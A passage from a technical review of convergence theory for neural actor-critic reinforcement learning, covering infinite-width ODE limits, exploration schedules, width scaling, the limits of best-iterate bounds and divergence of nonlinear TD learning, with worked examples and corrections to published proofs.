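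Projection might keep exact constants out of the critic's class, but the proof applies the condition to the difference between two networks, which may be constant even if neither network is. Functions close to a constant also force $\lambda_2$ to be small. If $V=1+g$ with $|g|\le\rho$, the left-hand side is at most $2\rho^2$, so $\lambda_2$ can be at most of order $\rho^2$. The authors argue that $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ can be made small because neural networks can approximate any continuous function. But a class that rich also contains functions arbitrarily close to constants, so making $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ small in this way drives $\lambda_2$ towards zero.

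The linear theory has a milder version of the same gap. Chen and Zhao assume that a certain matrix is negative definite and remark that this holds for tabular critics if the policy explores every state-action pair. That is true with discounting, but in their average-reward setting a tabular critic can represent constant functions, which make the matrix singular. A linear critic avoids the problem if no linear combination of its features is a nonzero constant.

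Adding a constant to $V$ does not affect the actor, which uses only $V(s')-V(s)$. A proof could therefore measure the critic's error after subtracting its mean, or fix the value of one reference state at zero. Either change would repair the exploration condition but leave the identifiability condition unchanged.

The theorem of Chen and colleagues remains valid as a conditional result, and some critics meet its conditions, such as a linear critic with independent features that cannot combine into a constant, given enough exploration. This critic has no linearisation error, so there is no width requirement, and the proof extends the single-trajectory rate of Chen and Zhao from finite to continuous action sets. The policy must keep its actions in a bounded range, as a truncated Gaussian does. For a wide neural critic, the theorem shows how the coupled errors would vanish if the critic's curvature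 did not shrink with width, but the tangent kernel rules this out.

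## Taking the online algorithm to infinite width

The finite-width proofs for simultaneous updates measure the critic's error in its weights, and their curvature constants shrink as the network widens. Lam and colleagues (first posted in 2024, revised in May 2026) take the width to infinity first and track only the outputs, so weight directions that leave every output unchanged no longer matter. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many outputs, one critic value and one actor score per state-action pair. In the limit, the outputs follow a system of ordinary differential equations (ODEs), and the convergence theorems are about its solutions.

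### The algorithm

Actor and critic each have one hidden layer of $m$ units and the usual $1/\sqrt m$ scaling. The algorithm takes its actions from a mixture of the actor's softmax policy $\pi_k$ and uniformly random choices:

$$g_k(a\mid s)=(1-\eta_k)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)+\frac{\eta_k}{|\mathcal A|}.$$

The exploration rate $\eta_k$ falls towards zero. The critic learns from an ordinary chain of states and the actor from a second chain with random restarts. Both chains take their actions from $g_k$.

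At step $k$ the critic observes the pair $x_k=(s_k,a_k)$ and the next state $s_{k+1}$, and the algorithm moves the critic's weights by

$$\frac{\beta}{m}\,\delta_k\,\nabla Q_k(x_k),\qquad \delta_k=r(x_k)+\gamma\sum_a g_k(a\mid s_{k+1})\,Q_k(s_{k+1},a)-Q_k(x_k).$$

Averaging over the next action, instead of sampling it, removes one source of noise. At the same step the algorithm moves the actor's weights, using the pair $\tilde x_k$ from the second chain, by

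$$\frac{\alpha_k}{m}\,\mathrm{clip}\big(Q_k(\tilde x_k)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_k(\tilde x_k),\qquad \mathrm{clip}(z)=\min\Big(\max(z,0),\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The clip stops an extreme critic value from causing a very large actor update. The critic's rate $\beta$ is constant, while the actor's rate $\alpha_k=(1+k/m)^{-b}$ decays, with $0<b\le1$. Lam and colleagues analyse two exploration schedules, a power law $\eta_k=(1+k/m)^{-q}$ and the more slowly decaying $\eta_k=1/(1+\log^2(1+k/m))$.

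They assume rewards between $-1$ and $1$, and an environment in which a random policy can get from every state-action pair to every state in exactly $n$ steps, for every $n$ at or above some $n_0$. If every action can lead to every state in one step, $n_0=1$. A corridor of five states with a wall at each end has $n_0=5$, and a 10-by-10 grid has $n_0=19$. The toy example of staying and moving has no such $n_0$, because no action leads back from state 2.

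Lam and colleagues state that it is enough if some policy leads from each state to every other state. That condition is too weak, because the proof needs the uniformly random policy to produce an aperiodic chain. An environment that always alternates between two states meets the condition, but its chain can return to its starting state only after an even number of steps.

### Why $m$ updates make one unit of time

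One update to a critic of width $m$ at $x_k$ changes the output at $x$ by about $\frac{\beta}{m}\,\delta_k\,\kappa(x,x_k)$. The kernel $\kappa$ is of order 1, so each update changes the outputs by order $1/m$, and it takes about $m$ updates to change them by order 1. This suggests rescaling time as $t=k/m$.

Each unit's weights move by about $m^{-3/2}$ per update, because the gradient scales as $1/\sqrt m$ and the step size as $1/m$. They move by at most about $m^{-1/2}$ in one unit of time, so the kernel keeps its initial value in the limit. The second-order error of one update is of order $m^{-5/2}$, which adds up to $m^{-3/2}$ per unit of time.

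The randomness in the data also averages out. In a short time $\Delta$, the policy changes by order $\Delta$ while the chain takes $m\Delta$ steps. At width 10,000 and $\Delta=0.1$, that is 1,000 steps, or about 15 mixing times for the chain that needs 66 steps to mix. As $m$ grows, the chain takes more steps under an almost constant policy, so the sum of the updates approaches $\Delta$ times their average under that policy's stationary distribution. Letting $\Delta$ go to zero then gives a differential equation.

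The argument requires both networks to update at every step. With these step sizes, a batch critic would need a number of updates proportional to $m$ for each policy, while each actor update would move the actor by only about $1/m$. Changing the policy by order 1 would then take about $m$ actor updates and $m^2$ critic updates, so no single rescaling of time would work for both networks.

### The limit ODE

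Write $Q_t(x)$ for the critic's value and $S_t(x)$ for the actor's score at rescaled time $t$. Let $\mu_t$ be the stationary distribution of the critic's chain under $g_t$, and $d_t$ that of the chain with restarts. In the limit,

$$\frac{dQ_t}{dt}(x)=\beta\sum_{x'}\kappa(x,x')\,\mu_t(x')\Big[r(x')+\gamma\sum_{s'',a''}P(s''\mid x')\,g_t(a''\mid s'')\,Q_t(s'',a'')-Q_t(x')\Big],$$

$$\frac{dS_t}{dt}(x)=\alpha_t\sum_{x'=(s',a')}d_t(x')\,\mathrm{clip}\big(Q_t(x')\big)\Big[\kappa(x,x')-\sum_{a''}\pi_t(a''\mid s')\,\kappa\big(x,(s',a'')\big)\Big].$$

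The bracket in the first equation is the average TD error at $x'$. The critic corrects this error at a speed proportional to how often the chain visits $x'$, and the kernel spreads each correction to the other pairs. In the second equation, the bracket is the amount by which an increase in $\log\pi_t(a'\mid s')$ moves the score at $x$. The kernel is the same in both equations and constant in time:

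$$\kappa(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')+c^2\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\big],$$

where $w$ and $c$ are one unit's initial hidden and output weights.

Except for the clip and an error of order $\eta_t$, the actor's equation is equivalent to

$$\frac{dS_t}{dt}(x)=\alpha_t\sum_{x'}\kappa(x,x')\,d_t(x')\,A_t(x'),$$

where $A_t$ is the critic's estimate of the advantage. Without the kernel, this is policy gradient ascent on a table of scores. In the one-state example with two similar actions and a kernel value of $\rho=0.9$ between them, the difference between the scores grows at $1-\rho=0.1$ times the speed it would have at $\rho=0$.

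The kernel can also move a score in the wrong direction. Suppose one state-action pair has advantage $+1$ and frequency 0.01, and another with a similar encoding has advantage $-1$ and frequency 0.5. If the kernel is 1 at each pair and 0.5 between them, the first pair's score changes at a rate proportional to $0.01-0.25=-0.24$, so it falls, whereas it would rise with a tabular policy.

The initial values $Q_0$ and $S_0$ are still normal random variables at infinite width, so two runs with different seeds follow different solutions of the same equations.

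### Averaging out data from a changing policy

The proof first bounds the linearisation error as above, then shows that the output paths cannot jump, since each update changes the outputs by order $1/m$. Every sequence of widths therefore has a subsequence along which the paths converge in distribution. The proof then shows that every such limit solves the ODE. The ODE has exactly one solution from each starting point, so the whole sequence converges to that solution.

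The difficult part is the data. The proof must show that

$$\frac1m\sum_{k<mt}\big(\mathbf 1\{x_k=x\}-\mu_k(x)\big)\to0,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the stationary distribution of the policy at step $k$, although the chain never runs long under any one policy. If the policy were frozen, exploration would make the chain forget its starting point at a geometric rate. Whatever the present pair, the probability of being at any given pair $n_0$ steps later is at least of order $\eta^{n_0}$.

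Let $P_k$ be the transition matrix between pairs under $g_k$. The proof uses the function

$$h_k(y)=\sum_{n\ge0}\big(P_k^n(y,x)-\mu_k(x)\big),$$

the expected number of extra visits to $x$, compared with the long-run average, for a chain that starts at $y$. The geometric rate keeps this sum finite. The function solves the Poisson equation

$$h_k(y)-(P_kh_k)(y)=\mathbf 1\{y=x\}-\mu_k(x),$$

and this lets the proof split each fluctuation into two parts:

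$$\mathbf 1\{x_{k+1}=x\}-\mu_k(x)=\big[h_k(x_{k+1})-(P_kh_k)(x_k)\big]+\big[(P_kh_k)(x_k)-(P_kh_k)(x_{k+1})\big].$$

The first bracket has mean zero given the past, so its sum over $m$ steps grows only as $\sqrt m$. The second bracket would cancel in the sum if $h_k$ never changed. The policy changes by order $1/m$ per step, so its sum over $m$ steps is of order 1. Both sums, divided by $m$, vanish as $m \to \infty$.

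For example, a two-state chain that switches with probability 0.1 at each step spends half its time in each state. If it starts in state 1, it is expected to make $0.5+0.4+0.32+\dots=2.5$ extra visits to state 1, so $h=2.5$ in state 1 and $-2.5$ in state 2. The first bracket then has a standard deviation of 1.5. Over 10,000 steps, the fraction of time in state 1 has a standard deviation of about $1.5/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.015$, three times as large as with independent samples.

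The bound on $h_k$ grows as exploration fades, because the chain mixes more slowly. The theorem therefore holds on any fixed interval of rescaled time, with the width going to infinity first. It gives no convergence rate in $m$ because the initial outputs converge only in distribution.

Wang and Sirignano (2021), in *Global Convergence of the ODE Limit for Online Actor-Critic Algorithms*, had proved the same kind of limit for the tabular case. Their algorithm has no network width, and $1/m$ is the step size. The ODE is the one above with the identity matrix in place of the kernel. Since the table starts from fixed values, the largest error over the interval goes to zero in expectation, not just in distribution.

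They assumed that the stationary distributions change at most in proportion to the policy, which fails in some simple environments. If two states each offer "stay" and "switch", and both switch with probability 0.001, the chain spends half its time in each. Raising one probability to 0.003 changes the split to 75:25. When the switching probabilities are smaller, an even smaller change in policy produces the same shift. Lam and colleagues instead prove a weaker property. Its constant depends on the smallest action probability, which exploration bounds from below on a fixed interval.

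### The critic and the exploration schedule

For the limit ODE, the critic's convergence follows from the argument for a fixed policy. Let $\varphi=Q_t-Q^{g_t}$ be the critic's error relative to the exploring policy, and let $Y=\frac12\varphi^\top\kappa^{-1}\varphi$. The inverse cancels the kernel in the ODE, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step for a fixed policy gives

$$\frac{dY}{dt}\le-\beta(1-\gamma)\sum_x\mu_t(x)\,\varphi(x)^2+C\,\alpha_t\,\|\varphi\|.$$

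The last term comes from the target's movement and is of order $\alpha_t$. The first is the critic's correction, whose rate can be as low as $\eta_t^{n_0}$ at the rarest pair, so the error relative to $Q^{g_t}$ is of order $\alpha_t/\eta_t^{n_0}$. This is the same lag as in the finite-width analysis, except that the critic's speed now depends on exploration.

In the five-state corridor, suppose the actor has learned always to go left and $\eta_t=0.1$, so that it goes right 5 per cent of the time. It then chooses "right" in the rightmost state about 4 times in ten million steps, so the critic learns the value of that state-action pair correspondingly slowly.

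If exploration fades too quickly, the actor changes the policy faster than the critic can learn about the rare pairs, and the error bound no longer shrinks. If it fades slowly, the critic evaluates a policy that differs noticeably from the actor's. The resulting bias is of order $\eta_t$. For the power-law schedule, the two errors give

$$\|Q_t-Q^{\pi_t}\|=O\big((1+t)^{-\min(b-n_0q,\;q)}\big).$$

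Exploration must therefore decay more slowly than the actor's rate, with $q<b/n_0$. The best exponent is $q=b/(n_0+1)$, which makes the two errors equal.

For the logarithmic schedule, Lam and colleagues state that the squared error is of order $(1+\log^2(1+t))^{n_0-2}/(1+t)$. This rate is too small to hold in general. In an example with one state, two actions with rewards 1 and 0, $\gamma=0.9$, and an actor that almost always takes the first action, exploration lowers both action values by about $4.5\,\eta_t$, which is 0.023 at $t=10^6$. With a constant of 1, the stated rate would bound the error by 0.00007.

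The last step of the proof contains an error. It uses the inequality $dY/dt\le-C_1\eta_t^{n_0}Y+C_2\eta_t^2$, which gives a bound on $Y$ of order $\eta_t^{2-n_0}$, and this does not shrink when $n_0\ge2$. Treating the bias separately, as Lam and colleagues do for the power law, fixes this and gives an error of $O(\eta_t)$, or $1/\log^2t$. Wang and Sirignano proved the same rate for the tabular case, and it is enough for the actor's theorems.

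This argument uses the inverse of the kernel, so it works only for finitely many state-action pairs. With infinitely many inputs, the kernel has eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero, so its inverse is unbounded. Cohen, Hebner, Jiang and Sirignano (2025) took a similar infinite-width limit for an actor-critic method that solves Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which describe optimal control in continuous time.

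### The actor's rate and its last iterate

Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel, and let $e_t$ be the critic's error plus the effect of sampling from $g_t$ instead of $\pi_t$, which is of order $\eta_t$. Writing $\nabla J$ for the gradient with respect to the scores, the ODE gives, up to constants,

$$\frac{dJ}{dt}\ge\alpha_t\big(\lambda\|\nabla J\|^2-e_t\|\nabla J\|\big).$$

Since $J$ is bounded, integrating shows that $\int\alpha_t\|\nabla J\|^2dt$ stays finite if $\int\alpha_te_t^2\,dt$ does. Dividing by $\int\alpha_t\,dt$, which grows as $t^{1-b}$ for $b<1$, bounds the weighted average of the squared gradient, and with it the smallest value up to time $t$:

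$$\min_{\tau\le t}\|\nabla J(\pi_\tau)\|^2\le\frac{C}{(1+t)^{1-b}-1}.$$

A smaller $b$ gives a faster rate, but the integral of $\alpha_te_t^2$ must stay finite. With the best exploration exponent, this requires $b+2b/(n_0+1)>1$, or $b>(n_0+1)/(n_0+3)$. The rate can therefore approach, but not reach, $t^{-2/(n_0+3)}$. Lowering $b$ below this threshold does not help, because the critic's error then dominates the average.

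| Example environment | $n_0$ | $b$ must exceed | Rate approaches | Increase in $t$ that cuts the bound tenfold | $b$ for the last-iterate theorem must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any action can lead to any state | 1 | 1/2 | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 times | 2/3 |
| five-state corridor | 5 | 3/4 | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times | 6/7 |
| 10-by-10 grid | 19 | 10/11 | $t^{-1/11}$ | $10^{11}$ times | 20/21 |

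These schedules keep exploration high for a very long time. For the corridor, $q$ is about 1/8, so 56 per cent of actions still come from the uniform distribution at $t=100$, which corresponds to a million updates at width 10,000.

Choosing $b$ and $q$ this way requires knowing $n_0$. The logarithmic schedule with $b=1$ works for every $n_0$, but its rate is only $1/\log(1+t)$, so halving the bound requires squaring $1+t$. The guarantee also takes effect late. For the corridor, with all constants set to 1, the critic's lag bound is $(1+\log^2(1+t))^5/(1+t)$, which stays above 1 until $t$ reaches about $10^{15}$.

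The gradient at the last iterate also goes to zero, though without a rate. Suppose it kept falling below $c/2$ and rising above $c$. Each rise requires the scores to move a minimum distance, which takes a minimum amount of $\int\alpha_t\,dt$. During that time the gradient is at least $c/2$, so $J$ increases by a fixed amount, apart from errors whose total is finite. Infinitely many rises would therefore push $J$ above its upper bound. The total error is finite only if $\int\alpha_te_t\,dt$ is, which is why $b$ is larger in the last column. A run therefore can't keep returning to bad policies, which a best-iterate bound would allow.

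The theorems about the actor have a gap when rewards are negative. According to the proof, the clip has no effect once the critic is accurate. But the clip replaces negative values with zero, and values can be negative when rewards are. For example, with one state and two actions whose rewards are $-1$ and $-0.5$, the critic correctly learns negative values for both actions and the clip turns both into zero. The actor then stops learning at whatever policy it has reached, even though the gradient there is not zero.

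Adding 1 to every reward fixes this. The true values then lie between 0 and $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is the range of the clip, and the best policy stays the same. Clipping an estimate therefore never moves it further from the true value, and the proof holds. Wang and Sirignano assume rewards between 0 and 1, so their setting does not have this problem.

### From a stationary point to the best policy

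To prove convergence to the best policy, Lam and colleagues use a function $u_t$ from Wang, Cai and colleagues' condition for neural actors. It is the ratio of the best policy's state-action frequencies to the current policy's, minus the same ratio for states alone. Lam and colleagues assume that $u_t$ stays bounded from some time onwards. The earlier condition required the network to approximate $u_t$, but at infinite width the scores can move in every direction, so only the size of $u_t$ matters. The performance difference lemma then gives $J^*-J(\pi_t)\le C\,\|\nabla J(\pi_t)\|$, and the last policy approaches the best one.

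The assumption is strong. In the toy example, $u_t$ grows without limit as the probability of moving goes to zero, so assuming a bound excludes the runs that settle on a poor, nearly deterministic policy. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be impossible to verify in practice.

Their stated rates for the gap are also too fast. They apply the rate for the smallest squared gradient to the gap, but the gap is proportional to the gradient, not its square. The correct rates are the square roots of the stated ones, which gives $1/\sqrt{\log(1+t)}$ for the logarithmic schedule, and at best close to $t^{-1/4}$ for $n_0=1$ and $t^{-1/8}$ for $n_0=5$. With a constant of 1, a gap of 0.1 under the logarithmic schedule requires $t=e^{100}$, whereas the stated rate gives $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

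In the tabular case, Wang and Sirignano need no assumption on $u_t$. They prove that if every state has positive starting probability, the limit actor converges to the optimal policy, with a gap of $O(1/\log t)$ at time $t$. This is likely because in a table each score moves in the direction of its own advantage, which is no longer true with the kernel.

### Dividing the outputs by a higher power of the width

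Georgoudios, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms*, divide the outputs by $m^s$ with an exponent $s$ between $1/2$ and 1. This multiplies the tangent kernel by $m^{1-2s}$, so they increase the step sizes from $1/m$ to $m^{2s-2}$ to compensate. Each update still changes the outputs by order $1/m$, and $m$ updates still make one unit of time.

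The limit is the same kind of kernel ODE, without the clip, but its starting point is zero. The random initial outputs are of order $m^{1/2-s}$ and vanish in the limit. In exchange, each weight moves further, by about $m^{s-1}$ per unit of time, so the kernel changes more during training. On a fixed interval of time, Georgoudios and colleagues bound the distance between the finite network and the limit by a multiple of

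$$m^{s-1}+m^{1/2-s}.$$

This is a rate in $m$, which the analysis at $s=1/2$ does not provide. The table evaluates the two terms at $m=10{,}000$, with constants set to 1.

| $s$ | Step size factor $m^{2s-2}$ | Kernel movement $m^{s-1}$ | Random initial output $m^{1/2-s}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0006 | 0.025 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.025 |

The sum is smallest at $s=3/4$, where it falls as $m^{-1/4}$. Georgoudios and colleagues also expand the outputs in powers of $m$. At $s=0.8$, for example,

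$$Q_t^m\approx Q_t^{(0)}+m^{-0.2}\,Q_t^{(1)}+m^{-0.3}\,Q_t^{(2)}.$$

The first two terms are deterministic, and only the last varies with the random seed. As $s$ approaches 1, more deterministic terms appear before the random one. Averaging several runs reduces the random term but not the deterministic corrections.

Georgoudios and colleagues describe the variance as scaling with $m^{1/2-s}$, but that is the size of the random term, and the variance is its square, $m^{1-2s}$. At $s=0.75$ and $m=10{,}000$, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.1 and the variance about 0.01. Both are smallest as $s$ approaches 1. For this reason, and because of their experiments, they recommend values near 1, although the bound on the total error is best at $s=3/4$. The theorem does not cover $s=1$ because the network then leaves the lazy regime.

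Raising $s$ removes the random initial output, but so does the paired initialisation of Çaycı and colleagues. Their method works at $s=1/2$, where the kernel changes least. Neither infinite-width theorem covers this initialisation as stated, because both assume that all units start independently.

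## Checking what a bound says as training time grows without limit

The finite-width theorems apply to runs of $T$ steps, and the infinite-width theorems apply to an ODE as time goes to infinity. A practitioner trains one network of fixed width and may continue indefinitely. To find what a theorem guarantees for that run, we can fix the width $m$, substitute it into the bound and all its conditions, and see what remains as $T$ grows.

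### Three kinds of bound at a fixed width

Both guarantees require a wider network for a longer run. The theorem of Wang, Cai and colleagues requires a width $m$ of order $K^6$ for $K$ actor updates. With constants set to 1, a network of 10,000 units meets this condition only up to $K=4$. The condition comes from a term $K/m^{1/4}$ in the bound, which at this width is $1/\sqrt K+K/10$. The bound is tightest at $K=3$, and by $K=100$ it exceeds 10, the largest gap possible when $\gamma=0.9$. Naskar and Aggarwal's theorem requires a width proportional to $T$, so 10,000 units cover a run of about 10,000 steps. A longer run needs a wider network from its first step. The proof doesn't cover this network after step 10,000, but that doesn't mean the network gets worse.

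The bound of Tian and colleagues on the average squared gradient is of order $T^{-1/2}+m^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithms and approximation error. For $m=10{,}000$, this expression is 0.02 at $T=10^4$, 0.011 at $T=10^6$ and 0.0101 at $T=10^8$, and it never falls below 0.01. By comparison, the poor toy policy that moves with probability 0.001 has a squared gradient of only 0.003. Bringing the limit below 0.003 takes more than 110,000 units. The theorem of Chen and colleagues has no width term, so only the approximation error remains as $T$ grows, but its constants depend on the width in a way that rules out very wide networks.

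Lam and colleagues first let the width $m$ go to infinity on a fixed interval $[0,T]$ of rescaled time, and then study the limit ODE as time goes to infinity. Their theorem therefore does not apply to a network of width $m=10{,}000$, or of any other finite width. The paper states that it does not study large but finite networks.

### Why the two limits cannot trade places

Suppose the distance between a network and its limit ODE were $e^t/\sqrt m$, up to a maximum of 1. This distance goes to zero at any fixed time as the width $m$ grows, but at any fixed width it eventually reaches 1 and stays there. A network of 10,000 units reaches 1 at $t=4.6$, after 46,000 updates, and a network of a million units does so at $t=6.9$. Multiplying the width by 100 therefore delays this by 2.3 units of time. A theorem that proves convergence on every interval $[0,T]$ is compatible with this behaviour, because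 its constant may depend on $T$ in any way.

Lam and colleagues' proof has constants of this kind. To average out the data, it bounds $h_k$, the expected number of extra visits to a state-action pair, by a multiple of $1/\eta_T^{n_0}$, where $\eta_T$ is the exploration rate at the end of the interval. The squared random fluctuation over the interval is then at most of order $T/(m\,\eta_T^{2n_0})$. In the five-state corridor ($n_0=5$) with the logarithmic schedule, increasing $T$ from $1{,}000$ to $10^6$ lowers $\eta_T$ from 0.021 to 0.0052 and raises the bound on $h_k$ about 950 times. Keeping the fluctuation bound unchanged would require about 900 million times as many units.

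Each unit's weights move by at most about $m^{-3/2}$ per update, or $t/\sqrt m$ after time $t$ ($mt$ updates). This bound guarantees a nearly constant kernel, and so the lazy regime, only while $t$ is well below $\sqrt m$. For 10,000 units, that means well under a million updates. The weights may move much less because errors of opposite sign cancel, but that needs a separate proof.

Sampling noise also makes a finite critic differ from the ODE, however long training runs. The critic's step size stays at $\beta/m$, so the noise keeps disturbing its estimate. In the earlier example with one state, one action, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of standard deviation 1, if each update uses a step of $1/m$, the standard deviation of the estimate settles at 0.022 for 10,000 units. The ODE has no sampling noise, and its critic's error goes to zero.

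A rate in $m$ would at least show how long the approximation lasts. Lam and colleagues give no such rate, and the rate that Georgoudios and colleagues prove holds only on a fixed time interval.

The tangent kernel theorem of Jacot and colleagues also covers only a fixed training period. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes the kernel for TD learning as constant throughout training, but its proposition likewise covers only an interval $[0,T]$.

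### Counting updates instead of time

With the logarithmic exploration schedule, the bound of Lam and colleagues on the smallest squared gradient is proportional to $1/\log(1+T)$, where one unit of the rescaled time $T$ is $m$ updates. This factor is 0.145 at $T=1{,}000$ and 0.072 at $T=1{,}000{,}000$. For a network of $m=1{,}000$ units, reaching these times takes a million and a billion updates, respectively. Halving the bound again requires $T=10^{12}$, or $10^{15}$ updates. At 10,000 updates per second, a billion updates take 28 hours and $10^{15}$ take about 3,200 years.

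A wider network follows the ODE more closely, but each unit of time then takes more updates, so with 10,000 units the same halving takes ten billion updates. The bound falls much faster under the power-law schedules when $n_0$ is small. For $n_0=1$ it falls almost as fast as $T^{-1/2}$, so the same billion updates reduce it about thirtyfold.

### Step sizes that depend on the planned length

Chen and colleagues use an actor step size of $c/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the length of the run. A run planned for 10,000 steps uses $0.01c$ throughout, and one planned for a million steps uses $0.001c$. The two runs differ from the first update onward, so the theorem's $T\to\infty$ limit is taken over a sequence of separate runs, not over one run that keeps training.

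With a constant step size $\alpha$, bounds of this type behave like $1/(\alpha T)+\alpha$, which approaches $\alpha$ as $T$ grows. If the shorter run, with $\alpha=0.01$, continues past its planned end, the sum falls from 0.02 at 10,000 steps to 0.0101 at a million, close to its limit of 0.01. A run planned for a million steps from the start would use $\alpha=0.001$, and the sum would reach 0.002.

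The effect is stronger for the step sizes of Li and colleagues, who prove a last-iterate bound for a linear critic without projection. Their step size shrinks geometrically from $\eta_0$ to $\eta_0/T$ over the planned $T$ steps. For $T=10{,}000$, these steps add up to about $1{,}090\,\eta_0$. All later steps, even infinitely many, add up to $0.11\,\eta_0$, so training past the planned end barely changes the critic, whatever data arrive.

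One fix is to train in stages, each twice as long as the last, and reset the step size at each stage. This works if the bound holds from any starting point. For the multiplicative actor update it does, but the bound is looser when the starting policy is far from the best policy, because it includes the divergence between the two. In state 1 of the toy example, that divergence is 0.69 for a uniform policy but 6.9 for a policy that moves with probability 0.001. Resetting the actor to the uniform policy at each stage avoids the larger divergence but discards what the actor has learned.

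Learning-rate schedules that don't depend on $T$ avoid this problem. Lam and colleagues decrease the actor's learning rate with $k/m$, and Kumar and colleagues decrease it as $k^{-2/3}$ in the tabular setting.

### What best-iterate and average-iterate bounds allow

Suppose the policy's gap is 0 except in three stretches, where it is 1: the 10 updates after update 100, the 100 after update 10,000, and the 1,000 after update 1,000,000. The table shows the run at the end of each stretch.

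| Update | Best gap so far | Average gap so far | Last gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 10,100 | 0 | 0.011 | 1 |
| 1,001,000 | 0 | 0.0011 | 1 |

If the pattern continues, the average never exceeds $1.2/\sqrt K$, so the run satisfies an average-iterate bound at the usual rate for every $K$. It also satisfies every best-iterate bound from the first update. Yet the bad stretches keep recurring, each ten times as long as the one before.

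Testing saved policies or picking one at random works when the goal is to choose a policy to deploy after training. Neither helps an agent that acts while it learns, because the agent uses its current policy.

For the logarithmic schedule, even the average mostly reflects early training. Lam and colleagues bound a weighted average of the squared gradient, with weights proportional to the actor's rate $1/(1+t)$. At $T=10^6$, half of the weight lies on the first 1,000 units of time, or 0.1 per cent of the run, and only 5 per cent lies on the second half. If the weighted average is at most $C/\log(1+T)$, the same weighted average over the second half can still be as large as $C/\log 2=1.4\,C$, and this limit does not shrink as $T$ grows. A separate theorem rules out large gradients throughout the second half when $T$ is large, because it shows that the gradient at the last iterate goes to zero,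 but it gives no rate and applies to the ODE.

A last-iterate theorem whose step sizes depend on the planned run length bounds only the final policy of each run. Kumar and colleagues' tabular theorem uses one step-size schedule for all run lengths, so it bounds the policy at every step of a single run.

### How nonlinear TD can diverge

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD with a linear critic converges with probability 1 along a single endless trajectory of a fixed policy. Their journal version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (1997), stresses that states must be sampled as often as they occur under the policy. They also found a nonlinear critic that diverges even when its states are sampled this way.

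The environment has three states in a ring. At each step the chain stays where it is or moves to the next state, each with probability $1/2$. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of every state is zero, and $\gamma=0.9$. The critic has a single weight $\theta$ and gives the three states the values

$$V_\theta=e^{\epsilon\theta}\big(a\cos\lambda\theta+b\sin\lambda\theta\big),\qquad \epsilon=0.01,\quad\lambda=0.866.$$

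Here $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular vectors of equal length whose entries sum to zero. As $\theta$ grows, $V_\theta$ spirals slowly outwards from zero.

For a table, the mean TD update in this plane is $\frac13(-0.775\,V+0.39\,V^\perp)$, where $V^\perp$ is $V$ after a quarter turn. It shrinks the values and rotates them, so a table spirals in to the correct answer. The one-weight critic can move only along its curve, whose direction at $V$ is $0.01\,V+0.866\,V^\perp$. Multiplying the two gives the speed of $\theta$:

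$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\frac{|V|^2}{3}\,(0.39\times0.866-0.775\times0.01)\approx0.11\,|V|^2.$$

This is always positive, so $\theta$ and the values grow forever. The part of the update that shrinks $V$ is nearly perpendicular to the curve and has almost no effect, while the rotation pushes the critic outwards. This cannot happen with a linear critic, because its weights can move in the direction of the error relative to the fixed point.

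The example is artificial, but Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, prove that a diverging critic exists for every chain whose mean TD update has a rotating part, meaning that its matrix has a non-real eigenvalue. They also ran the spiral with targets that add up several rewards before using the critic's estimate, and it converged with three rewards. This is because one step of the chain turns a vector in this plane by 60 degrees, so three steps make half a turn and leave no sideways push.

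Another remedy changes the learning rule. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation* (2021) tests TD with gradient correction, which trains a second set of weights at a different speed, on two such spirals. Over 40 simulated trajectories, the gradient norm of the method's objective went to zero, which shows convergence to a stationary point but not necessarily to the correct values.

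### When wide networks avoid divergence

Brandfonbrener and Bruna give two conditions for ordinary TD, both for the mean update in continuous time and a fixed policy. The milder one is homogeneity: multiplying all weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. ReLU networks that train all their layers, without bias weights, have this property. The critic's own output is then a direction in which the weights can move, which excludes spirals. From any initial weights, and at any width, the size of the estimates keeps returning to within any margin of

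$$\frac{\|R\|_\mu}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the expected reward in each state. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma=0.9$ this can be 10, which is also the largest possible true value. The theorem therefore excludes permanent blow-up and promises no accuracy. Nor does it limit the excursions between returns. A stronger version does, but it assumes that the output grows whenever the weights do, and two identical ReLU units with opposite signs violate that, since their outputs cancel at any size.

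The other condition gives convergence to the true values. It requires the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel to stay below a number that measures how reversible the chain is. For the three-state ring, that number is 8.9. With the limiting ReLU kernel and three unit-length inputs at 60 degrees to each other, the ratio is 2.5. It reaches 8.9 when the inputs are about 30 degrees apart. But the condition must hold at every weight vector that training could reach, and only the lazy regime keeps the later kernels close to the initial one.

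Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, prove convergence in that regime for all $t\ge0$, with no final time $T$. They multiply the model's output by a scale $\alpha$ and divide its updates by $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is large, a small movement of the weights changes the output a lot, so the model behaves almost linearly. They assume a finite state space, a model whose gradients can produce any change in the outputs, and a small enough initial output. Under these assumptions, the squared error shrinks exponentially and the weights never move further than order $1/\alpha$ from their initial values. On a shifted version of the spiral, TD diverged with $\alpha=1$ and converged to a local solution with $\alpha=100$.

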